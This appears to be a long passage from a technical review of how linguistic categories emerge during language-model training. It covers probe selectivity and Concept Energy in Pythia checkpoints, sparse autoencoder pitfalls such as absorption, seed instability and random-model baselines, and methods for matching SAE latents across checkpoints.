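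Wang and colleagues found that control scores barely changed during training in the Pythia models, so for many properties the selectivity curve was the accuracy curve moved down. Two properties had negative selectivity at every checkpoint: the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend on context, which makes them harder to read than a random label attached to a word. Their selectivity still rose steadily, so zero is not a sensible cutoff for calling a category readable.

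### From a curve to a date

Let M(tᵢ) be the selectivity at checkpoint tᵢ. Wang and colleagues look for the interval with the largest rise per unit of log training step,

[M(tᵢ₊₁) − M(tᵢ)] / (ln tᵢ₊₁ − ln tᵢ),

and date the category's emergence to the midpoint of that interval on the log scale, t = √(tᵢ · tᵢ₊₁).

Suppose selectivity is 0.04 at step 128, 0.12 at step 256, 0.24 at step 512 and 0.31 at step 1,000, and then stays there.

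| Interval | Rise in selectivity | Change in ln(step) | Rise per log unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 256 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 256 to 512 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The curve is steepest in the second interval, so the category emerges at √(256 × 512), or about step 362. If the slope were measured per training step, the first interval would be the steepest, because it covers only 128 steps. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses another definition, the number of steps needed to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of the best score. By the 90% rule, this category emerges at step 1,000. The three methods give different dates for the same curve, and the latest is more than five times the earliest.

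The log scale suits checkpoints whose spacing roughly doubles, because it treats the intervals about equally. But precision is limited, since with 19 checkpoints a layer's date can take only 18 values, most of them a factor of two apart. Wang and colleagues then take a weighted average of the dates across layers, which can fall at a point in training when selectivity is changing little. For word frequency in Pythia-1B, selectivity rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 usable layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others, so the average falls between these two periods.

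The step at which a category becomes readable can depend more on the choice of examples than on the formula. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied the same kind of probe to four sets of sentence pairs at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps. Pairs that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted", were separable by step 1,000, the first checkpoint after initialization. Positive and negative sentiment became separable at step 2,000. In a third set, the moral difference depended on a mild word in context, such as lying to parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, and the pairs became separable at about step 5,000. Grammatical and scrambled sentences became separable at step 6,000.

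Even the third set had lexical clues. A classifier given only the words in each sentence, without their order, reached 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probes transferred, which is better evidence for a general category than success on an ordinary held-out test.

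By step 4,000 the probe for loaded words had reached about 95% accuracy and could show no further change. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise the activations could absorb before accuracy fell below 60%. This tolerance kept changing after accuracy had leveled off, but much of the change disappeared after a correction for the size of the activations. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) scores how well separated the categories' clusters are instead of using classification accuracy. It also compares its speech models with one trained on sounds other than speech. Unlike a comparison with an untrained model, this shows how much of the structure comes from learning about sound in general.

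### Earlier measurements

Probing across checkpoints predates Pythia. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for a million steps and fitted linear classifiers at checkpoints during training. Scores for part of speech and phrase type rose quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Scores for semantic roles, such as who did what to whom, peaked near step 150,000 and then declined slightly, so a category can become less readable with further training.

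Liu and colleagues probed about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, another model of the BERT family. On their classifier-based linguistic tests, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of training. They compared the model with classifiers on random word vectors and on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, instead of using random labels.

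Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, found an even earlier rise. They used published checkpoints from five BERT models, each trained from a different random starting point for two million steps. For many tasks, the first trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already contained close to the final amount of information, so they repeated the early phase of training and saved 29 more checkpoints. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part of speech and topic passed 90% of their final scores within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Grammatical dependencies took about 100,000 steps, and named entities kept improving after that.

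Instead of selectivity, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorize many separate cases takes a long description, so codelength comes closer to measuring how easily the category can be extracted. They divided each codelength by the one for the model at step 0. They also found that the directions used by probes on models with different random starts were more than 80 degrees apart at the same step, close to a right angle. A probe from one training run is therefore of little use in another, even when both models represent the category equally well.

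These models fill in gaps using words on both sides, and the studies defined "learned" differently, so their timings are not directly comparable with Pythia's. But selectivity for part of speech also rises early in Pythia-410M. On average across layers, it rises fastest just before step 500, after about a billion tokens, or 0.3% of training.

### Concept Energy

A probe shows when a category is readable but not whether the training objective was influencing it at the time. Wang and colleagues tried to measure that influence with a quantity they call Concept Energy.

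For each prediction, one can calculate how much the next-token loss would change if each number in an activation moved slightly. These sensitivities form a vector, the loss gradient g, with 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M. The weights of a probe with C classes define C − 1 directions, which together span the concept's subspace. The first step is to find the share π of the gradient's squared length that lies in this subspace, summed over many predictions:

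π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. The predictions came from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, with up to eight positions in each.

On average, a random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures a share k/d of the gradient, so a larger subspace captures more by chance. Wang and colleagues correct for this by calculating log₂[π / (k/d)], where π is the share that the probe's subspace captures. They call the result Optimization Engagement. Concept Energy is the difference in Optimization Engagement between the real probe and the control probe.

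The part-of-speech probe has 16 classes and 15 directions, so a random subspace would capture 15/1,024 of the gradient, or about 1.5%. Suppose the real subspace captures 3% and the control subspace 2%. Their engagements are 1.03 and 0.45, so the Concept Energy is 0.58, meaning the real subspace captures 1.5 times as much of the gradient as the control.

The measured effects are smaller. From step 64 onward, the median Concept Energy in Pythia-410M was 0.38 for part of speech, or about 30% more than the control, 0.34 for named entities, and 0.10 for verb meanings, or 7% more than the control. It was 0.11 for one of the word-sequence statistics, less than the 0.21 by which the engagement of a single random direction typically varies. Concept Energy was still positive in 87% of combinations of layer and checkpoint from step 64 onward at 410M and in 90% at 1B, compared with 55% and 59% during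 the first 32 steps.

### Whether the energy comes first

Wang and colleagues expected the loss to concentrate on a concept before the concept became readable. To test this, they compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in selectivity. They treated the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart (a factor of √2). The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts at 410M parameters and 9 of the 12 at 1B.

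This result depends heavily on choosing the first peak. About 45% of the layer curves have more than one peak, and choosing the first always gives the earliest step. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the highest point of each curve, and again using the step by which half of the total positive energy (the area under the curve on a log scale) had accumulated.

| Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
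|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of cumulative energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Under the cumulative definition, the lead almost disappears. For individual layers it reverses. In Pythia-410M, the energy event comes earlier in 93 of 288 cases and later in 139. The cumulative date is necessarily late when energy stays positive long after its peak, so these results do not refute the claim about a first burst. But the main comparison uses the first peak of one curve and the largest rise of the other, a choice that favors the hypothesis.

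The headline counts also combine two kinds of concept: five numerical word statistics and seven categories. The energy event comes earlier for all five statistics in both models. In the 410M model, it also comes earlier for six of the categories and at the same time for the other. But in the 1B model, it comes earlier for only four categories, at the same time for two and later for one.

Part of speech is the clearest case, because every layer of both models has exactly one energy peak. It is also the only concept whose energy event does not come before its selectivity event in either model. The two events coincide at 410M, and the energy event comes slightly later at 1B. They also coincided at 410M when Wang and colleagues split the data in half and fitted a separate probe on each half, one to measure energy and the other to measure selectivity. The evidence supports an early burst of loss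 sensitivity for many concepts, but not a general rule that the loss concentrates on a category before a probe can read it.

### When the model's behavior catches up

The delay between readability and behavior is longer, at least for subject–verb agreement. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the text before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. Each sentence had one to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". To measure behavior, they checked whether Pythia-410M assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark.

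Selectivity rose most steeply at step 297, the energy event occurred at step 357, and BLiMP accuracy rose most steeply at step 1,414. The first two count as coinciding, so the loss signal did not precede readability here either. Step 1,414 is the geometric midpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, about two checkpoint intervals after the other two events. In *Learning to Read Out*, a probe for agreement in the larger Pythia-6.9B likewise reached high accuracy before the model's own choices improved.

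Part of this delay could come from the probe. A rule that uses only the last word before the verb predicts the verb's number with 84.7% accuracy on these sentences, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps. Random control labels do not remove the advantage of the last word, because they measure how well a probe can memorize words, not how much real words reveal about the answer. Some of the early rise near step 300 may therefore reflect this shortcut, and agreement itself may have become readable closer to when the model began to use it.

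## Extracting features without labels and checking that they are real

A linear probe needs labeled examples of a category to find it, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units in a large set. Researchers then inspect these units, called latents, to see whether any of them matches a category. This can reveal categories that nobody thought to test, but there are no labels to check the latents against, and one that looks meaningful may not correspond to anything the model has learned.

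### From an activation to a few latents and back

For an activation h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first formula, the encoder, gives each latent a score, a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant, as in a linear probe. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. The second formula, the decoder, multiplies each remaining latent's strength by that latent's decoder direction and adds up the results. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of a few feature directions, which is the form activations take under the superposition hypothesis. Researchers hope that training finds the directions the model itself uses.

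SAE types differ mainly in their activation function, σ. Suppose four latents have scores of 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.0. The oldest type uses ReLU, which removes negative scores, so it keeps the first three. TopK keeps the k highest scores, so with k = 2 it keeps 2.0 and 0.9. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, it keeps 2.0 and 0.4.

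Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². ReLU SAEs also need a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, because otherwise too many latents would stay active. Some latents die, meaning they stop firing, and the main loss then gives them no signal that could revive them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as dead after more than 20 consecutive batches without firing. An extra loss term then trains the dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the active ones missed.

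Researchers usually report one of two reconstruction scores. Explained variance is the R² of the reconstruction, or 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If the next-token loss is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when zeros replace the activation and is 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 4.8 of the 5.0 increase, or 96%.

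### One latent, several, or none

Whether a category gets its own latent depends partly on the dictionary's width (its number of latents) and on how many latents may be active at once. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the researcher finds all the resulting latents.

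*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome outcome, in which a latent can fail to fire even though its feature is present. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, as "dog" occurs only where "animal" does, the latent for feature 0 fired only if feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features.

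The sparsity penalty explains this. If both features have strength 1, using two separate latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, merging the two frees one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the narrower latent absorbs the general feature. Categories in language models are prone to absorption because they form hierarchies in which the vector for "mammal" already contains the vector for "animal".

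They found a real example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to represent words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the category on which it fires.) But this latent did not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" fired, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but it had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The model was therefore still using the "starts with S" feature for "short", even though the "starts with S" latent did not fire.

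Gemma Scope SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse. The best balance between precision and recall came at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no setting removed it.

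An SAE can also have no latent for a category. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss nearly every rare category.

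The number of active latents can matter as much as the type of SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a test with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents (k = 20) but only 23.4% with 50.

Absorption can mislead researchers who compare checkpoints. Suppose an "animal" latent fires on "dog" at one checkpoint but not at the next. The model may have lost part of the category, or "dog" may have become distinct enough to get its own latent, which then absorbed "animal". The second case would look like a loss even though the model had learned something.

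### Automatic labels

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models instead. An explainer model reads the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "adverbs of frequency". A scorer model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new passages. In detection scoring, it identifies the passages in which the latent fires. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the scorer judges whether those are the words on which the latent fires. Researchers usually summarize the results with the AUC, the probability that a real case gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

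A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent is good. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that separated Italy from other countries with an AUC of 0.989, but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A label can also be too broad. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

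Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score does not show which part of the process failed. The SAE may have split a concept arbitrarily between two latents, or the explainer may have missed a shared word ending or topic. A high score is weaker evidence if the test passages are easy. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as well supported only if it also holds up on hard negatives, cases that resemble the category but don't belong to it. For a "plural noun" latent, these would include verbs such as "runs". The test should also include plurals without an "s", such as "children".

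### Latents from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high label scores show that a model has learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with its checkpoint at step 0 and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these copies kept the trained word vectors. In another control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the vectors for "dog" in two different sentences were unrelated.

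Llama 3.1 70B labeled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores differed more between trained and randomized models at 70 million parameters. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and randomized models.

One latent from step 0 of Pythia-6.9B shows how this can happen. Its top-activating passages contained the word "trainers", once each for tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. The untrained model could not tell these meanings apart, but it gave the token a similar vector each time. An SAE can pick out such a vector, and a scorer can easily predict where a single word will occur. Multiplying activations by random weights also preserves their sparse structure. If h = Dz, where z has few active entries, then Wh = (WD)z,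 so z stays the same and only the directions change.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates trained models from randomized ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its firing across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized models it was usually lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A category such as "place name" should produce latents of this kind, so a high label score is much stronger evidence of a real category when the latent fires on many words.

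Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, the decoder directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In others, the encoder or decoder stayed fixed. The constrained SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of how well a few latents identify known categories (0.69 against 0.72).

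This weakens the standard benchmarks, but the version with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting vector and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that vector (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### The same data, a different seed

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave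 it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Wider dictionaries and a larger k lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. With nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Some of them had good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only that other SAE might have concluded that the model had no such category.

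Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, took activations from a different model and part of the network, and did not require the encoder vectors to match.

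| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstructions. Among the others, JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with fewer unstable latents, so instability does not depend only on reconstruction accuracy. Some instability also remains after longer training. In the main TopK setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

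The unstable latents fire less often than the stable ones and matter less to the model. Removing them did far less damage to the reconstruction and to next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Labels mention substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, whose labels more often describe phrases and grammatical roles. Abstract categories may therefore be more reproducible than latents overall.

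Latents that change from seed to seed are not pure noise, however, because the subspace they spanned in one SAE accounted well for the unstable directions in another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. Directions within the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a plane. When a category's latent disappears under a new seed, the model may still represent the category in the same subspace.

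Agreement between seeds is also one of the better signs that a latent reflects training. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although many latents still had good labels. This evidence comes from only one model.

### More data for the autoencoder

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, even the SAEs trained on small budgets came close to the reference in reconstruction and in detecting known categories, but many of their latents differed from the reference's. By the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used, 2.2% of BatchTopK latents matched the reference with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share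 rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

More data therefore helps, but good benchmark scores do not show that the latents have converged. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries converge as data grows only under certain conditions, including that there is a single best set of features and that training finds it. Results with different seeds suggest that real SAEs do not meet these conditions. The match rates may even overstate how well independent runs agree. In two of the three example pairs the paper describes, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights.

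### How latents compare with plain probes

When labels are available, a plain probe usually detects a category better than a probe built on SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a place is in Manhattan or a headline ran on the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they selected up to 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them.

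SAE probes beat the plain methods on 2.2% of the datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the plain probe still used only the last token. Once the plain methods could also combine information from all tokens, the rate fell to 8.7%. SAEs gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one positive result from other researchers also came from a comparison with last-token probes, but caution that the studies differ in other ways.

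Work from 2026 has not reversed this finding. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, so labeling mistakes cannot explain a gap. Plain probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The new SAE variant in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones clearly on a standard benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a method whose latents agree better across seeds, but it performed about as well as the best SAEs on the same datasets.

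One advantage of latents is that they are learned without labels, so they cannot inherit labeling errors. In a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the panel more often than a probe trained on the original labels. SAEs are thus most useful for suggesting categories, while probes are better for determining when a known category becomes readable. The absence of a latent is weak evidence that the category is absent.

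### Checks for a checkpoint study

Like a probing study, a study that trains SAEs at several checkpoints should include step 0, using the same text and SAE settings as for the other checkpoints. A copy of the final checkpoint with its weights randomized but their scale preserved is a useful second comparison, because weights also change in size during training and step 0 doesn't account for that. In Heap's experiments, such copies resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did.

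Researchers also need to train SAEs from several seeds at each checkpoint. If two SAEs from one checkpoint share 42% of their latents and two from different checkpoints share 40%, the difference is almost no evidence that the model changed. Reusing one seed for every checkpoint does not solve this problem, because a shared starting point can make the dictionaries look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, and they suspect this contributed to the close matches other researchers had found between layers.

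Finally, the study should report a reconstruction score at every checkpoint. Explained variance is usable throughout training, but loss recovered is meaningless near step 0, when the model predicts badly whatever its activations are. Suppose explained variance rises from 0.60 to 0.85 between two checkpoints, and a latent for legal text appears at the second. The model may have learned the category in between, or the first SAE may have missed it. Fitting a simple probe to the activations from each checkpoint helps to distinguish these cases. If the probe can already detect the category at the first checkpoint, the latent's appearance does not show when the category emerged.

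## Following features with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint

An SAE describes a model at one checkpoint, and its latents come in no particular order. To follow a category through training, researchers have to decide which latent at the next checkpoint, if any, continues the current one. They can train an independent SAE at every checkpoint and match the latents afterwards, or they can use a warm start, in which each SAE begins from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, so latent 500 at one checkpoint corresponds to latent 500 at the next. Independent SAEs tend to exaggerate change between checkpoints, while warm-started ones tend to hide it. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains SAEs at six checkpoints but does not follow individual latents, which avoids the choice.

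### Matching by firing or by direction

Two latents can resemble each other in where they fire or in what they add to the reconstruction. Researchers compare firing by running the same text through both checkpoints and correlating the two latents' activation strengths across tokens. They compare what the latents add to the reconstruction by taking the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses decoder directions because comparing them avoids the large amount of data that correlations need.

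Matching latents by direction can give different results from matching them by when they fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that SAEs with perfect reconstructions can contain latents that share a direction but never fire together, or latents at right angles that always fire together. A category's direction may change during training while the words in it stay the same. Matching by direction would then record that one feature disappeared and another appeared, while matching by firing would record that the same feature survived.

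Similar firing is fair evidence that two latents also have the same function. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) compared retrained SAEs and found that tests based on correlation and on the effect of removing a latent agreed for 79% to 86% of latents. But *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that in one layer of an image model, 208 of 512 strongly matched pairs failed a test of whether removing each latent had the same effect.

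Researchers can match each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules match nearly the same latents. Both rules will pair latents that have little in common, so researchers discard pairs whose similarity falls below a cutoff.

### An example with three latents

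Suppose a sample has 100 tokens and each latent is either on or off. At the earlier checkpoint, one latent fires on eight animal tokens, another on eight place tokens, and a third on eight uses of the word "court", with no overlap. At the later checkpoint, one latent fires on five of the animal tokens, all mammals, and another fires on the other three, all birds. A third fires on four of the eight place tokens and on four unrelated tokens.

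For latents that fire on a and b of N tokens, and together on c of them, the correlation is

r = (Nc − ab) / √(a(N − a) · b(N − b)).

For "animal" and "mammal" this gives (500 − 40)/591, or 0.78.

| Earlier latent | Later "mammal" | Later "bird" | Later "place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 0.78 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| "place" | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| "court" | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches "animal" with "mammal", "place" with "place" and "court" with "bird". Only the first pair meets the cutoff of r = 0.5, so one feature is recorded as surviving, two as disappearing and two as new.

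The model may not have changed. "Bird" counts as new only because "animal" already has a partner, even though their correlation of 0.60 is above the cutoff. "Place" would have counted as surviving if the two latents had shared five tokens (r = 0.59) instead of four. "Court" may be missing because SAEs with different seeds learn partly different latents. Even the one surviving match is doubtful, since the earlier latent fired on all the animals and the later one fires only on mammals.

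Feature splitting has a predictable effect on such records. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a latent splits into parts that fire on separate inputs and carry equal shares of its squared strength, its similarity to each of n parts is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four, so a category that splits five ways seems to die. (Their measure does not subtract the averages, but it is close to r for latents that seldom fire.)

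How strict a cutoff of 0.5 is depends on the type of SAE. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, followed SAEs through their own training on activations from a frozen Pythia-160M. Hungarian matching between a barely trained SAE and its finished version gave an average firing similarity of 0.13 for a TopK SAE and 0.68 for a ReLU SAE, in which about half the latents fired on any token. On that measure, a cutoff of 0.5 would reject most chance pairs in the TopK SAE but accept most in the ReLU SAE.

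### Starting each dictionary from the last

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced a warm-start method called SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They justify it with a bound on how far one training step can move the activations. If the gradient has length at most G, and a change in the weights moves the activations by at most L times the size of that change, then a step with learning rate η moves the activations by at most ηLG. An SAE for one checkpoint should therefore need only small corrections at the next. The argument is weaker in practice, because most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

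The method takes little compute. For a version of Pythia-410M trained on deduplicated text, Xu and colleagues trained the SAE at step 0 on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and each later one on 15 million. The total for all 57 checkpoints is about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every SAE used 300 million.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured how much stability a shared starting point can produce by itself. It trained SAEs repeatedly on Pythia-160M and calculated a normalized distance between their matched directions. The distance was 0.200 with random starts and 0.112 when every SAE began from the same directions. A warm-started latent may likewise keep its direction because nothing in training changes it, even after the model has stopped using the feature.

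Warm starts can also hide births and deaths, because a latent can keep the same number while its meaning changes. One latent in Xu and colleagues' study fired at step 0 on the word "firm" in every sense, and by the end of training its top examples were all about companies. Other latents switch to a different word or concept, which Xu and colleagues call shifting. With independently trained SAEs, the same history might have appeared as one latent dying and another being born. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-Track cannot follow every early feature to the end of training, and describe it as a tool for studying general dynamics.

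### Phases, formation and drift in SAE-Track

Xu and colleagues read the passages on which each latent fired most strongly and labeled the latents by hand. A token-level feature responds to one word, such as "century". A concept-level feature responds to several related ones, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. They describe three phases:

- In initialization and warmup, token-level features are already present and the other latents look like noise.
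- In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form. The examples come from steps 5,000 to 11,000, or about 3% to 8% of training.
- In the convergent phase, both kinds settle into stable meanings.

Individual latents either keep a token-level meaning throughout training, shift to another meaning, or begin as noise and later group around a word or concept.

To measure formation without relying on labels, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context on which a latent fired most strongly at the end of training. They then went back through the checkpoints and calculated

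M(t) = S(t) − R(t),

where S(t) is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations for those 25 tokens at checkpoint t, and R(t) is the same average for random tokens. If S is 0.7 and R is 0.3, for example, M is 0.4. Token-level features had high values from the start. Concept-level features began lower and rose gradually, with word-ending features such as "-ed" and "-ing" in between. The curves were mostly smooth, which counts against the idea that concepts appear in a sudden jump.

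This measure avoids the problem of false persistence, because only the final SAE chooses the tokens and the similarities come straight from the model. However, choosing tokens this way biases the measure toward a rise over training. The 25 tokens fit the latent best at the end of training, so they would probably look less similar at any other checkpoint, even if the category had not changed. New examples of the same category would give a fairer curve. The measure also cannot detect a category that formed early and later disappeared. It fails when all activations point in nearly the same direction, as they did early in training in one small GPT-2 model, because M cannot exceed 0.02 if R is 0.98.

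To measure drift, Xu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its final version. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and then leveled off at a high value. Many directions kept moving after their latents' meanings had settled.

Some of this pattern would appear however the model changed. Each direction has a similarity of 1 with itself at the final checkpoint, so the curve for any direction that drifts steadily will rise toward the end. Extra training can also move an SAE's latents even when the model is fixed. In Yang's experiment with a fixed model, firing patterns resembled their final form no more than chance for about the first 200 SAE training steps, then changed quickly and settled by about step 15,000. A useful control would be to keep training an SAE on a single checkpoint for another 15 million tokens and measure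 how far its directions move.

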